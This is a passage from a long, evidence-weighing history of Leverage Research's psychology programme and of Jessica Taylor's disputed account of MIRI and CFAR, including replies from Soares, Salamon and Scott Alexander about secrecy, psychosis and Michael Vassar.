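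In June 2025 Davis Kingsley, a CFAR instructor, offered to teach some classes at a summer camp. According to CFAR, other instructors joined in and the classes grew into a "mini-workshop". That November CFAR held its first standard workshop since 2022, beginning a pilot programme that mixed old and new classes, and scheduled another in or near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. Salamon had said in 2022 that she wanted future workshops to focus people on investigating or building things in the world rather than on fitting their minds to a ready-made plan. An instructor from CFAR's early years described the teaching of that time and asked how closely the new version resembled it. Salamon rated the resemblance at about five out of ten.

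## Leverage Research

Leverage Research, another Bay Area nonprofit, took debugging much further than CFAR did. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, believing that the world's hardest problems persist mainly because people don't understand human behaviour well enough. He wanted a small group to work out how the mind works, use that knowledge to become more capable, and then improve society. The group broke up in 2019. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, wrote that she had developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress and had prayed for months to rid herself of demons.

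Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were there. For *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), the journalist Lydia Laurenson interviewed Anders and several former staff on the record, and professional fact-checkers reviewed her article. She is a close friend of some of her interviewees and shares their interest in spiritual practice. Leverage has also published its own history, in which it admits to bad management, but it has an interest in repairing its reputation.

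Anders drew his plan as about ten connected boxes, starting with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ending with "Improve the world as much as possible". He pitched his ideas to Jaan Tallinn in a New York hotel room, with a spreadsheet that showed him working over a hundred hours a week. Tallinn soon gave him $100,000, and Peter Thiel later gave hundreds of thousands. Leverage Research (2023) writes in its own history that the group peaked at 45 people and that its nonprofits spent $3.8 million over eight and a half years. MIRI spent about twice that amount in 2020.

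Researchers could largely choose their own projects. Early on, they ruled out work on AGI because they thought it too risky. In 2014 they turned down a $10 million venture fund so they could concentrate on psychological training. A year later they created Paradigm Academy, a for-profit sister company that planned to train people in return for a share of their future income. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years the group would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline.

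### Connection Theory, charting and belief reporting

Anders devised Connection Theory in 2008. According to the theory, people do everything for the sake of certain basic goals. A bad habit must therefore serve some goal, given what the person believes, and should disappear once the belief changes. To find the belief, Anders used charting, in which people draw their goals and beliefs as boxes joined by arrows.

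Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, used charting on the discomfort he felt when he walked past strangers. He and a colleague traced the feeling to his beliefs about how society labels some people as creepy, then discussed those beliefs until he felt them change. He told Laurenson that waves of relaxation went through his body and he was less anxious in public afterwards.

In 2014 the group added belief reporting, a way for people to test whether they believe a statement or its opposite. Staff often combined it with charting. Both methods depend on what people notice in their own minds, so if a colleague suggests that someone holds a hidden belief and the person then finds it, the suggestion may have created the belief.

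LessWrong's readers had questioned the theory in 2012, after Luke Muehlhauser introduced it there. A commenter on *In defense of attempting hard things*, a later memoir by Leverage's former head of operations, recounts the exchange. Yudkowsky asked what the theory predicted that mainstream cognitive science did not. Anders answered, roughly, that it made no new general predictions, but that a detailed map of one person's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. PJ Eby, a reader who knew the self-help literature well, replied that anyone who studies a person that closely will predict them better, whether or not the theory is true. Eby's objection was strong, and Leverage made little further effort to persuade LessWrong.

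Anders also argued against relying on controlled trials. He asked Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. Alterman would hardly need a control group to conclude that the pills worked. He and his colleagues decided to look for effects this large and trust their own observations.

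The argument works for levitation because people never float by themselves. But anxiety comes and goes, and people who expect to feel better often do. One researcher said her cluster headaches were much better eight years after a charting session, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from charting.

### Sessions with one's manager

In September 2021, an anonymous LessWrong user who had friends at Leverage posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a list of facts that the user thought people around the group already knew. Paid members trained other members and had to attend charting or debugging sessions with their own "trainer", who assessed their work and acted as their therapist. Perhaps half of the paid members lived in the group's apartment building in Oakland, and some foreign staff depended on their jobs for visas.

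An employee who admitted a weakness was admitting it to someone who judged their performance. Anyone who wanted to get away from a trainer might also have to give up their job, home and friends. Anders dated employees, and according to Laurenson, many staff thought his relationships affected who received the organisation's resources.

Recruiters warned people that the work could be painful and read out a list of apparent side effects that included shaking, severe depression and paranoia. When James Dama, a physicist who joined in 2017, heard screams and crying through the walls, colleagues assured him that this was a standard result of the psychology programme. The warning was honest, but it led people to see distress as part of the process, which made it harder to notice when something had gone wrong.

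From April 2012 Leverage also restricted what members could tell outsiders. It hoped to set off a cycle in which people who understood the mind better would become better at studying it, similar to the intelligence explosion that MIRI feared in machines. Like MIRI, it worried that others would misuse its results. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, members signed an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything, and one received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. As at MIRI, secrecy kept out people who might have found mistakes, and at Leverage those people might also have noticed that staff were getting hurt.

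### From bodywork to a belief in demons

Around 2016 researchers began to find areas of their minds that they could not focus on. Some called the boundary "the partition", after the divisions of a computer's hard drive. The next year a visiting teacher made bodywork, a form of alternative medicine based on touch, a large part of the psychology programme. Staff combined it with charting, so that one person questioned a subject while another touched them and described any ideas or images that came to mind.

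In one such session Anders pictured a warehouse with packages moving on conveyor belts. Two colleagues said they had found the same warehouse. The coincidence impressed them, but they lived and worked among people who constantly discussed their inner lives, and an image can easily spread through conversation.

Staff called things they perceived in the mind's eye "intention objects", and these sometimes seemed to have a will of their own. Members of at least two subgroups came to think that some of these objects were contagious. Dama, who had experience modelling diseases, looked for an explanation in introjection, a psychologists' term for absorbing another person's qualities into one's own mind. Staff regarded the common experience of hearing someone's voice in one's head after a heated discussion as a minor case of it. Dama and a few colleagues developed a model in which the mind copies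 what it has absorbed, as a cell copies a virus. He brought together representatives of the main subgroups, who tried to find and treat each person's emotional weak points to give that person a kind of immunity.

Some staff took literally the idea that people could pass "intention objects" to one another. The idea was reasonable as a metaphor, since moods and fears do spread, and some people catch them more easily than others. But Tee Barnett, who worked in the same group as Curzi for a time, says colleagues told him he was passing on intention objects "sort of like a germ". They claimed to sense this whether or not he could, so he had no way to prove them wrong. They asked him to avoid a good friend, but he refused and left the subgroup.

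According to Barnett, this subgroup called some intention objects demons or entities, and held ten-to-fifteen-minute group meditations to clear them. He found the meditations surprisingly helpful. Other staff were slower to use such words or did not believe in the objects, which made quarrels hard to settle. Members remember several months around the end of 2018 as the "Intention War", when people feared that colleagues might infect or attack them.

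Freeman asked for a simple test of a related claim, that people could sense information about one another from a distance. He suggested putting someone behind a wall and asking only whether anyone was there. A clear success would have been easy to demonstrate and hard to explain away. Colleagues brought him examples they considered proof, but he could always think of another way they might have got the information.

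One employee, Emily Crotteau, had already tried to slow the work down. She was known for her skill at bodywork, and on 4 July 2018 she called a meeting about its safety. She had seen bad headaches, fever and fear after sessions, and her colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. According to Crotteau, Anders later told her she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. He says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson points to the pressure for money, since bodywork impressed funders quickly and Anders still had ten masters to deliver.

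### Zoe Curzi's account

Curzi's essay, published on Medium, was the first detailed public description of life at Leverage. It covers her time there from 2017 to 2019 in more than eight thousand words. Freeman recalls that staff hoped to find out what makes a few people as effective as Elon Musk and to train others to match them. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* adds that members thought theirs was the only organisation with a plan that could save the world. That belief would have given a member a strong reason to put up with almost anything.

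Curzi described many months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She felt she had picked up specific demons from other members, and prayed for hours most nights to get rid of them. "If this sounds insane, it's because it was", she wrote, but she also said the demons had real effects on her. She later recognised many of her symptoms on a list of after-effects of leaving a cult.

Curzi also described pressure to sign an agreement about sharing information. She says Anders asked her at least three times and told her each time that everyone else had signed. But a participant in the discussion of *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* knew of another member who had refused. It was also alleged in that discussion that Anders had everyone who left sign an "unofficial NDA" promising not to talk badly about Leverage. One reader objected that outsiders could not form an accurate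 picture if former staff could not even say they had disliked working there, and asked to see the wording. The wording matters because a promise to keep research private is much easier to defend than a promise not to criticise an employer.

Former colleagues dispute parts of the essay. Curzi believed that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break", but the person she most likely meant denies it, and Laurenson found little evidence that anyone had a psychotic episode. Staff did use the word "séance", as Curzi reported, but some say she misrepresented what they were doing. One member of her working group respects her experience but remembers many details very differently. Barnett's account, however, supports Curzi's strangest claim, that people in the group believed harmful objects were contagious and tried to control one another on that basis.

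### The inquiry and the other staff

Anders discussed Leverage with Anna Salamon on 23 October 2021, and a transcript later appeared on LessWrong, according to the links collected under *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. Leverage also held an internal inquiry and published the results in April 2022. It found that experiences were generally positive but estimated that three to five of about 45 people had had very negative ones. Leverage accepts that Curzi's bad experiences were genuine but disputes much of her account. The mistakes it lists include disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance of conflict and too much reliance on psychological solutions.

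Crotteau and Dama took part in the inquiry and now think it "whitewashed" the project. They have reason to distrust an organisation's investigation of itself. The figures are also less reassuring than they look. Three to five people is 7% to 11% of the group of 45, but not everyone in the group worked on one another's minds, and the proportion may have been much higher among those who did.

Anders told Laurenson in 2024 that his reasoning "did not work nearly as well" during this period, perhaps partly because of the psychological experiments. The admission is serious because he was deciding whether those experiments should continue.

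Others valued their time there. Crotteau herself remembers the early years as "very, very idyllic". Olli Payne attended a Paradigm workshop in June 2018 and found the tools "incredibly useful". But he worked at Paradigm only from August 2019, after the break-up, so his experience is weak evidence about the conditions Curzi described. Freeman is a better witness because he was there throughout, and he still thinks his colleagues were close to discovering something real.

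The head of operations, who writes as Cathleen, defends the project at length in *In defense of attempting hard things*, but Leverage counts her among the people who had very negative experiences. She recalls that close colleagues turned against her for reasons she never learned, and that her trainers had come to believe negative things about her "mental setup", which people sometimes hinted at but never explained.

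### Which groups came to harm

Freeman spent much of 2017 and 2018 looking for a business that could pay for the group's other projects. He, Alterman and several others settled on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, and founded the company now called Reserve. Freeman had used charting for years and occasionally helped the psychology researchers, so exposure to the techniques alone does not explain who was harmed. Investors and customers could reject his team's product, whereas the psychology researchers were trying to change one another and could judge their success only by their own impressions.

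*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a post by an anonymous user, mentions outsiders the user knew who said that charting with a Paradigm coach had helped them greatly. The user had also heard members who charted a lot describe lasting dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from oneself. The outsiders probably had fewer sessions, and could stop without upsetting the person who judged their work.

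The research on intention objects alone does not explain Cathleen's case, since she ran operations and her account is mostly about overwork, conflict and colleagues' judgements of her. Shared housing and trainers with two roles cannot be the whole explanation either, because most of the severe problems Laurenson describes date from 2018, after members had lived together for years. The most plausible explanation is that bodywork and the theory of contagion gave people new reasons to fear one another, while the overlap of work, home and therapy left them with few places to recover or get a second opinion.

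This comparison rests on about a dozen people, most of whom chose their own projects. Those most drawn to exploring their minds may have been more vulnerable to begin with. But Nihal Singh and Barnett both had some source of judgement that the group did not control. Singh, who stayed at Leverage and largely kept out of the Intention War, had a firm Sikh faith, and Barnett refused when colleagues tried to choose his friends.

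### What rationalists and effective altruists knew

Leverage was an early and useful ally of effective altruism. In 2013 it hosted the movement's first community conference at its house in Oakland. The philosopher Peter Singer joined by video call, and Holden Karnofsky and Thiel appear in the promotional video.

Leverage and Paradigm later helped with the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Leverage hired four of the 18 fellows. Leverage says participants reported very positive experiences. But one fellow, commenting on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, wrote that parts of the programme felt like psychological experiments conducted without informed consent. This fellow and some others had not known that Leverage was involved.

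Leverage blames competition for much of the later hostility. Effective altruist organisations wanted to hire the same people, and rationalists worried about losing donors, although Leverage says it raised only $8,000 from one MIRI donor in 2013. Competition probably did make relations worse, but it does not explain Eby's criticism of Connection Theory, or an anonymous complaint on the EA Forum in August 2018 that Leverage had produced very little for the time and money spent. The poster later identified himself in the discussion of *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. He rated Leverage about nine for how far it distorted people's sense of reality, and gave no more than seven to MIRI, CFAR or any other organisation he named.

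By 2018 people in the community were also gossiping about séances and demons. The anonymous user posted in September 2021 after repeatedly meeting people who had not heard basic facts about Leverage, which was raising money again. Friends of members could ask around, but a newcomer considering a job there might not have known there was anything to ask about. Curzi's essay reached far more people and inspired Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, interviewed many people, hoping to publish a full account, but never finished it.

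The community judged Connection Theory well but the organisation behind it badly. In 2012 anyone could read the theory and argue with it in public. Mainly members and their friends knew what happened inside the organisation, and many of them had reasons to stay quiet. The user who later listed the facts stayed anonymous partly to avoid a reputation for saying unflattering things about Leverage.

### After the break-up

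On 30 June 2019 Anders gathered the staff in the room where photographs on the wall showed who worked on what. He told them that the project no longer served its purpose and, in tears, took the photographs down. Members had a month's notice, and some received a little money to tide them over. Leverage attributes the failure to inexperienced leadership, a breakdown of cooperation between teams, and the effects of research into intention objects.

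Leverage still exists as a much smaller institute whose staff do not live together. It studies how scientific fields begin, starting with the history of electricity, and publishes its case studies. In 2021 it limited donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, so that it would not grow faster than the public's understanding of its work. It made an exception for the Thiel Foundation, which agreed to give $135,000 a year. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe told LessWrong's readers in *Updates from Leverage Research* (2021) that the institute was no longer active in their community.

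The group's old methods are still in use, although the group itself has ended. Leverage Research considers belief reporting and basic charting generally safe and planned to release them to the public with warnings. Many former psychology staff now coach private clients, so people who never belonged to Leverage are using techniques that nobody has tested in a controlled trial. Crotteau and Dama, who are now married, both coach and say they have not fully recovered.

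Former members often say that Leverage's psychological research produced many important discoveries, but little of what Leverage has published supports this. Anders has accepted a $100 bet, which he wins if, before October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on work from before 2019 receives at least 100 citations from people who never worked there.

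## Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR, and the replies

Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage encouraged Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017, to describe her own experience. Taylor was also provoked by the blogger Aella's remark that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented problems like those at Leverage, which she thought was plainly false. In October 2021 she argued in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time. Two months later she answered her critics in a longer essay, *Occupational Infohazards*.

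Taylor claimed that similar things had happened at both organisations. She did not want to argue about which was worse, but many of the replies were about how severe those things had been. She also disliked the word "cult" because it suggested that normal companies were safe, and she believed that many of them damaged their employees too.

Taylor said she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university. She had turned down a job at Google because she thought AI safety mattered more and she wanted to work with people who took the Sequences seriously. She did some of her best research at MIRI, including work on logical induction, which later helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its funding for MIRI. She also met many of her friends through MIRI and LessWrong.

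### What Taylor described

Taylor's most specific complaint was about secrecy between colleagues. She says that when MIRI began to keep projects private in 2017, it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project would then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

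Taylor also wanted to publish an estimate of when AGI would arrive. She says people discouraged her on the grounds that open discussion among rationalists would make AGI come sooner. She later published similar work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. As Soares remembers it, she believed at the time that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes. Even if she was mistaken, publishing her estimate would have let others find the mistake.

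The pressure to defer to Yudkowsky came mostly from other people. Someone in the community told Taylor that if she doubted AGI was near, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. She also recalled Anna Salamon complaining that Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier and was now one of its critics, was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that people who could not agree on a leader would lose their motivation. Salamon has since said she was worried about bias, because Vassar was giving people reasons to think less of others but not reasons to think more of them.

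Taylor's colleagues believed that the future depended on very few people. They expected MIRI to work out how to build a friendly AI before anyone else could build AGI, because its staff were "actually trying" and others were not. Several people told her that humanity would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Taylor gradually came to feel that solving the problem was uniquely her job. She did not object to ambition, and pointed out that the small group who developed quantum mechanics had changed history. But she thought that a group convinced of its own importance tends to stop learning from outsiders, and that its members feel pressure to do, or pretend to do, more than they can.

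In October 2017, about four months after she left MIRI, Taylor had a psychotic break. She had taken psychedelics and gone several nights without sleep. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, then had months of severe depression. During the break she believed that she was evil and had done enormous damage to the world with her mind. She connected this belief with her job, where for over a year people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that something as simple as a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had spent time in psychiatric hospitals, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

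Taylor thought Leverage had handled such experiences better because its members could talk fairly openly about whether one person can plant something harmful in another's mind, whereas people around MIRI and CFAR called those who raised the subject crazy. She may be right that facing such fears alone is worse, but open discussion at Leverage also helped spread the belief in contagious mental objects.

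### Replies from MIRI and CFAR

Soares, Taylor's former manager, wrote that she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them". He was sorry that her time at MIRI had ended badly and praised her research. He also worried that a critical reply from a former employer might discourage others from speaking. But he felt she had misunderstood him, and remembered many such misunderstandings from their conversations.

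One reply concerned MIRI's plan to save the world. Taylor had written that Soares often talked about the need for a plan, such as getting a limited AI to design nanotechnology that could copy a human mind into a computer. The copy and a small group of people could then take over the world and make it safe. Soares said this was only his best concrete idea at the time and that he had not been very confident in it. He added that by "we" he had meant humanity, and that Taylor had perhaps heard "MIRI". Taylor thanked him and added a link to his correction.

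Soares replied in more detail after Taylor's December essay. He remembered that various researchers had wanted to work in private and had then spent a lot of time discussing how much to hide, including who was working on what. He had told them to come to him if they had trouble, hoping to get them back to their research. Taylor remembered hearing at a meeting about a policy set by MIRI's leadership. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. They could both be remembering the same events, since an employee can easily take a manager's attempt to cut short a tedious discussion as an order.

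Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, doubted the comparison with Leverage but found the internal secrecy the most worrying part of Taylor's account, partly because she hadn't known about it. Another commenter, whose recollections Soares said roughly matched his own, agreed that people in and around MIRI and CFAR had major mental health problems significantly more often than the general population. The commenter also confirmed that Yudkowsky and Soares had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others that AGI might arrive soon, but saw nothing sinister in that.

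Salamon went further than anyone else in accepting the criticism. She said at first that Taylor's post spoke for her, and that for most of the previous six years she had strongly resisted seeing the patterns it described. She also admitted in this discussion that she had manipulated CFAR's staff. Two colleagues told her they were frustrated because readers would now think CFAR had been about as harmful as Leverage. One of them said that, as far as he knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had slept with a subordinate, whereas Geoff Anders had dated employees at Leverage. He added that CFAR had not made staff promise to speak well of it, that it encouraged them to publish their ideas, and that it trained workshop mentors to avoid causing psychological harm.

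Salamon agreed with most of this, although she thought he understated how many people debugging had affected and how bad it had sometimes been. She guessed that an ordinary American would be at least ten times more horrified watching a randomly chosen member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than watching a randomly chosen employee of MIRI or CFAR. But she also thought CFAR and the average workplace each did more than a tenth as much damage to people's "basic human capacities" as Leverage had in those years. A reader called this extreme and asked for evidence, since she had spent a decade mostly among people connected with CFAR. Nobody had measured any of this. The other frustrated colleague had first called Leverage "an order of magnitude worse", then changed it to "substantially worse" because the number did not refer to anything in particular.

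Some staff described very different experiences. One, who had run CFAR's main workshops and then moved to MIRI, said that Taylor's experience "greatly disresembles mine", though he added that this did not make hers false. He objected to treating "MIRI/CFAR" as a single thing because, he said, the two had very different cultures. Even within CFAR, he thought a hundred hours with some colleagues would harm nobody, but he would want anyone who spent that long with certain others to have plenty of support. His friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he was at CFAR, whereas Taylor had felt cut off from old friends and family. But he did recognise the sense of being special. He had once argued with a colleague who credited Bay Area rationalists with perhaps 1%, or perhaps 10%, of the world's ability to get things done.

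These accounts are good evidence that many people were happy at MIRI and CFAR, but weaker evidence of how the organisations treated dissent, because employees who agreed with the leadership about AGI had no occasion to find out. Taylor disagreed, and several colleagues confirm that people tried hard to change her mind. It is less clear whether this amounted to coercion, as she put it in December. She told Soares that she was not accusing him of intentionally coercing her. She also said that she had overestimated the danger she was in, which had made her more afraid than she needed to be.

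### The dispute over Michael Vassar

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought Taylor had left out the most important part of the story. In a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he wrote that she had belonged to an informal circle around Vassar. He alleged that its members saw ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt and tried to free people from it with difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics. He alleged that this made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and sometimes psychotic, and that the circle then discouraged them from seeking treatment.

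Alexander believed that most, and maybe all, of the people in the cluster of breakdowns Taylor described had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, a small group hostile to CFAR. He thought the breakdowns were linked to MIRI and CFAR mainly because Vassar's circle drew people from the same social network. He admitted he did not have hard evidence for all of this. He also said Vassar had been very kind to him and had not harmed anyone on purpose, and that many people who worked with Vassar had stayed well.

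Alexander's medical argument does not depend on who caused anyone's psychosis. Taylor had written that psychosis "doesn't have to be a bad thing" if people explore it in a supportive environment. Alexander replied that it is so rarely useful, and so dangerous, that people should treat it as an emergency. An employer who takes at face value the fears of someone becoming psychotic may delay the care that person needs. Taylor answered that she had never claimed demons were real and had only wanted people to discuss such experiences. She had also read Alexander as saying that talk of demons and auras was itself an emergency. He clarified that he meant psychosis, of which such talk might be a symptom.

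Alexander later spoke to Vassar and added an update to his comment. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one broad part of the rationalists' social network. They also agreed that this part included some people Vassar had influenced, although he might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people then spread, which Vassar denied. The update is much weaker than the original comment, in which Alexander claimed that Vassar's circle was actively causing the breakdowns.

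Much of the defence of Vassar comes from his friends. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer who thought that one of the breakdowns under discussion was probably his own, said Vassar "had nothing to do with causing" it. Vassar had suggested he try cannabis and psilocybin, but Davis had always refused. Vassar also visited him in hospital, which Davis found very helpful. Another person who had been psychotic said the main cause was casual drug use, for which Vassar had told them off. A third said Vassar had been central to their delusions, but described little direct contact with him and many other causes.

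*Occupational Infohazards* reproduces a message that Vassar sent to Davis on 9 October 2017, around the time of Taylor's breakdown. Vassar wanted to know how similar Taylor's case was to Davis's, and wrote, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is the only contemporary document in the dispute about Vassar. It counts against the idea that he was pleased when his friends became ill, but it also suggests that he had noticed several such cases. Taylor says he believes that mental states slightly closer to psychosis can make people more productive thinkers, which is a milder version of what Alexander alleged.

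Taylor's account of her own illness supports Vassar on some points and not on others. She had tried psychedelics before she talked to him much, partly because a friend who taught at CFAR events had told her that CFAR could not legally recommend a certain drug, "but...", though she no longer remembered how the sentence ended. Two former CFAR employees remembered staff discouraging drug use. When she became ill, friends looked after her at home for about a week, then decided, in communication with Vassar, that she should go to hospital, so he did not simply oppose psychiatry. He had also suggested a medication to help her sleep, but it made the psychosis worse. She thought his suggestion was a reasonable guess, but that he might have predicted the effect if he had thought more carefully.

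Taylor pointed out that rationalists were congratulating themselves on being saner than Leverage, whose staff had feared that colleagues could damage their minds, even though some rationalists wanted to keep people away from Vassar for much the same reason. She argued that either a few conversations with Vassar could make someone psychotic, in which case Leverage had perhaps been right to study such effects, or they could not, and Alexander's accusation had no basis. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He disliked suggesting that conversation could be dangerous, but thought that anyone who believes in cults or emotionally abusive relationships must accept something similar.

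He could have given a simpler answer, because his theory does not need any mysterious power. Someone can do harm by recommending drugs to vulnerable people, or by persuading them that psychiatrists and old friends cannot be trusted. Alexander moved towards this view later in the discussion, when he suggested that Vassar might be good at spotting people close to psychosis, and that he then encouraged them to take drugs. That is still an allegation, and Davis's experience supports only part of it.

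Davis offered another explanation. Vassar had told him that he sought out people who scored high on psychoticism, a trait in Hans Eysenck's theory of personality. Anyone who chooses friends this way will know more people who have breakdowns, even if he does them no harm. Kosoy made a similar point about MIRI, observing that people with a talent for this research, or an interest in it, often seem to have mental health problems already, and she included herself. An unusual number of breakdowns among Vassar's friends or MIRI's researchers is therefore only weak evidence that Vassar or MIRI harmed them. Stronger evidence would require a comparison with similar people who never met Vassar or worked at MIRI, and nobody in the discussion had such figures.

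The two explanations are also hard to separate because the same people belonged to both circles, and Vassar's circle had no list of members. Taylor had worked at MIRI, talked to Vassar and read widely in the community, so each side could cite her case as evidence. She knew of two former MIRI employees who had been psychotic since 2017 without having talked much to Vassar or the Zizians. If she is right, Alexander's "maybe all" was wrong, but his "most" could still be correct.

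### Taylor's answer in "Occupational Infohazards"

Yudkowsky and others thought Taylor's first post was misleading because it said so little about Vassar's role. In *Occupational Infohazards* she gave a much fuller account of what she believed had made her ill, which she attributed mostly to her work. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including the possibility that someone would build an AI that tortured enormous numbers of people. MIRI considered this unlikely but bad enough to plan for. Taylor thought that a person with this job would naturally ask whether she might cause it herself, and during her psychosis she believed that she had created hell.

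Taylor thought the main problem was that she could not discuss such ideas, not that they were too dangerous to discuss. The information that employees and donors needed to judge MIRI's claims was secret because it was dangerous, and so was the information they needed to judge the danger, so they could only trust the leadership. The best example she could think of MIRI trying to help with the strain was an offer to have Salamon teach her how to keep secrets, which she did not take up.

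A critic of the essay doubted that even 5% of people who know about such scenarios come to fear that they will personally create hell, and said Taylor had not explained the connection. Taylor had not claimed that her job made a breakdown inevitable, but the objection does show how little a plausible story about one person can establish. Fears about AI may have shaped the content of her delusions without causing the illness, just as a religious person's delusions may be about God. Three nights without sleep and a psychedelic drug could be enough to explain why she became ill when she did.

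Taylor guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had. She also said it made little sense to attribute it to individuals. Her full list of influences included Alexander's novel about hell, Carl Jung, Martin Heidegger and Jesus Christ. Such a long list makes it harder to blame Vassar, as she intended, but also MIRI.

Taylor was more convincing about why she had become suspicious of her colleagues. Alexander had said that Vassar made people paranoid about MIRI, but Taylor remembered noticing problems before she talked to Vassar, and feeling relieved when he took them seriously. She had also learned suspicion at MIRI. When she proposed persuading researchers at DeepMind to care about safety, Yudkowsky and Soares told her that this was naive, because DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons. Soares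 says he meant that persuasion might take too long. Taylor argued that MIRI's leaders expected conflict with other organisations but made an exception for their own, while Vassar made no such exception.

Taylor had at least one documented reason for distrust. In 2017 she objected to a misleading statement about OpenAI on MIRI's blog, which described MIRI as "excited". Soares told her it was not a lie, because "excited" could mean a strong feeling without meaning a good one. In late 2021 he admitted that he had posted "political banalities" on the blog in those years. The statement was a poor example of the honesty that MIRI's founder had taught, although polite statements about other organisations are very common and this one did not mislead donors about MIRI's own work. A researcher who had heard Soares's defence might reasonably wonder what else her manager considered truthful.

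Other parts of the essay rest on much weaker evidence. Taylor said she had had reason to fear for her life if she published some criticisms of MIRI, because a Google employee had told her a rumour that the organisation's researchers had once discussed killing people who came close to building AGI. She had never heard such a discussion herself, and in her first post she had said she would have bet strongly against anyone trying to kill her. She also alleged that people were covering up the circumstances of two suicides in the wider community, and treated the lack of public discussion as strong evidence of this. However, people often avoid discussing a suicide in public out of respect for the family, or for fear of encouraging others.

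Taylor corrected both posts many times, adding Soares's objections and fixing a detail she had wrongly filled in about one of the deaths. Most people do less when strangers attack their account of the worst period of their life. But nearly all the corrections made her claims milder. One commenter concluded that when Taylor summarised what somebody had said, there was a more than 50% chance that the speaker had meant something else. That figure is probably too harsh, because most of the corrections came from people she had criticised, who had an interest in sounding more moderate. Still, her reports of her own experience deserve more trust than her summaries of what others meant.

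### What the two sides agree on

Once the corrections are included, Taylor and her critics agree about more than the tone of the discussion suggests.

| Subject | Both sides accept | Rests mainly on one person's memory | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy inside MIRI | Some researchers kept their projects private from colleagues | Taylor complained about the rule at the time | Whether MIRI told researchers not to ask, or Soares only offered to help |
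| AGI timelines | MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner and tried to persuade Taylor | People discouraged her from publishing an estimate | Whether the pressure on her was coercive |
| Yudkowsky's authority | Salamon objected to Vassar's effect on people's opinions of others | Someone told Taylor that disagreeing meant thinking herself better than Yudkowsky | Whether Salamon wanted to protect a leader or prevent bias |
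| Saving the world | MIRI's leaders discussed ways to end the danger from AI | Several people said there was no hope without Yudkowsky | How much of the plan was meant for MIRI itself |
| Breakdowns | Taylor and several others in the same network became psychotic around 2017 | Two former MIRI employees became ill without much contact with Vassar | How far MIRI, Vassar or drugs contributed |

Agreement on the facts would not settle who was responsible. Taylor accepted that Leverage was easier to hold responsible than MIRI or CFAR, because it was clear who belonged to Leverage. CFAR invited different people to different events, and many of those who had breakdowns had never worked for it or for MIRI. Taylor became ill months after she had left MIRI. Neither organisation chose her friends, gave her drugs or decided how to look after her.

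However, employers are responsible for the conditions they control, and MIRI controlled its secrecy rules and what it asked researchers to think about. An employer can foresee that some staff will struggle if their job involves imagining catastrophes and they may not discuss it freely with one another. It could arrange for them to talk in confidence to a professional outside the community. One reader suggested that MIRI and CFAR do this regularly, preferably with a non-rationalist psychologist.

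MIRI and CFAR also gained from the social circle because it supplied recruits who already shared their aims. This gave them some duty to warn people about dangers they knew of, but not to supervise everyone's private life, which would have made them more like Leverage. In practice, volunteers did the work. One person in CFAR's circle recalled spending over 200 hours on cases of psychosis, partly because the community felt like their own backyard. They mostly stopped around 2018, partly because of a conflict with Vassar.

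### What the votes can show

According to *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor's first LessWrong post had a score above +200 before Alexander commented on it. By December the post's score had fallen to +61, while his comment had reached +382. Either readers had changed their minds about the post or different readers had arrived. Taylor inferred that people thought Alexander had discredited her.

The scores do not show how many people thought so. Some votes on LessWrong count for more than others, and a reader who replaces an upvote with a downvote changes the score by twice the value of the vote. If each vote counted for two points, 35 readers who switched would lower a score by 140, which is roughly how far it fell. The timing suggests that Alexander's comment had a large effect, but Soares and many former colleagues were also replying in those weeks. The site sorted comments by score, so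 once Alexander's was popular, later readers were more likely to see it before the others.

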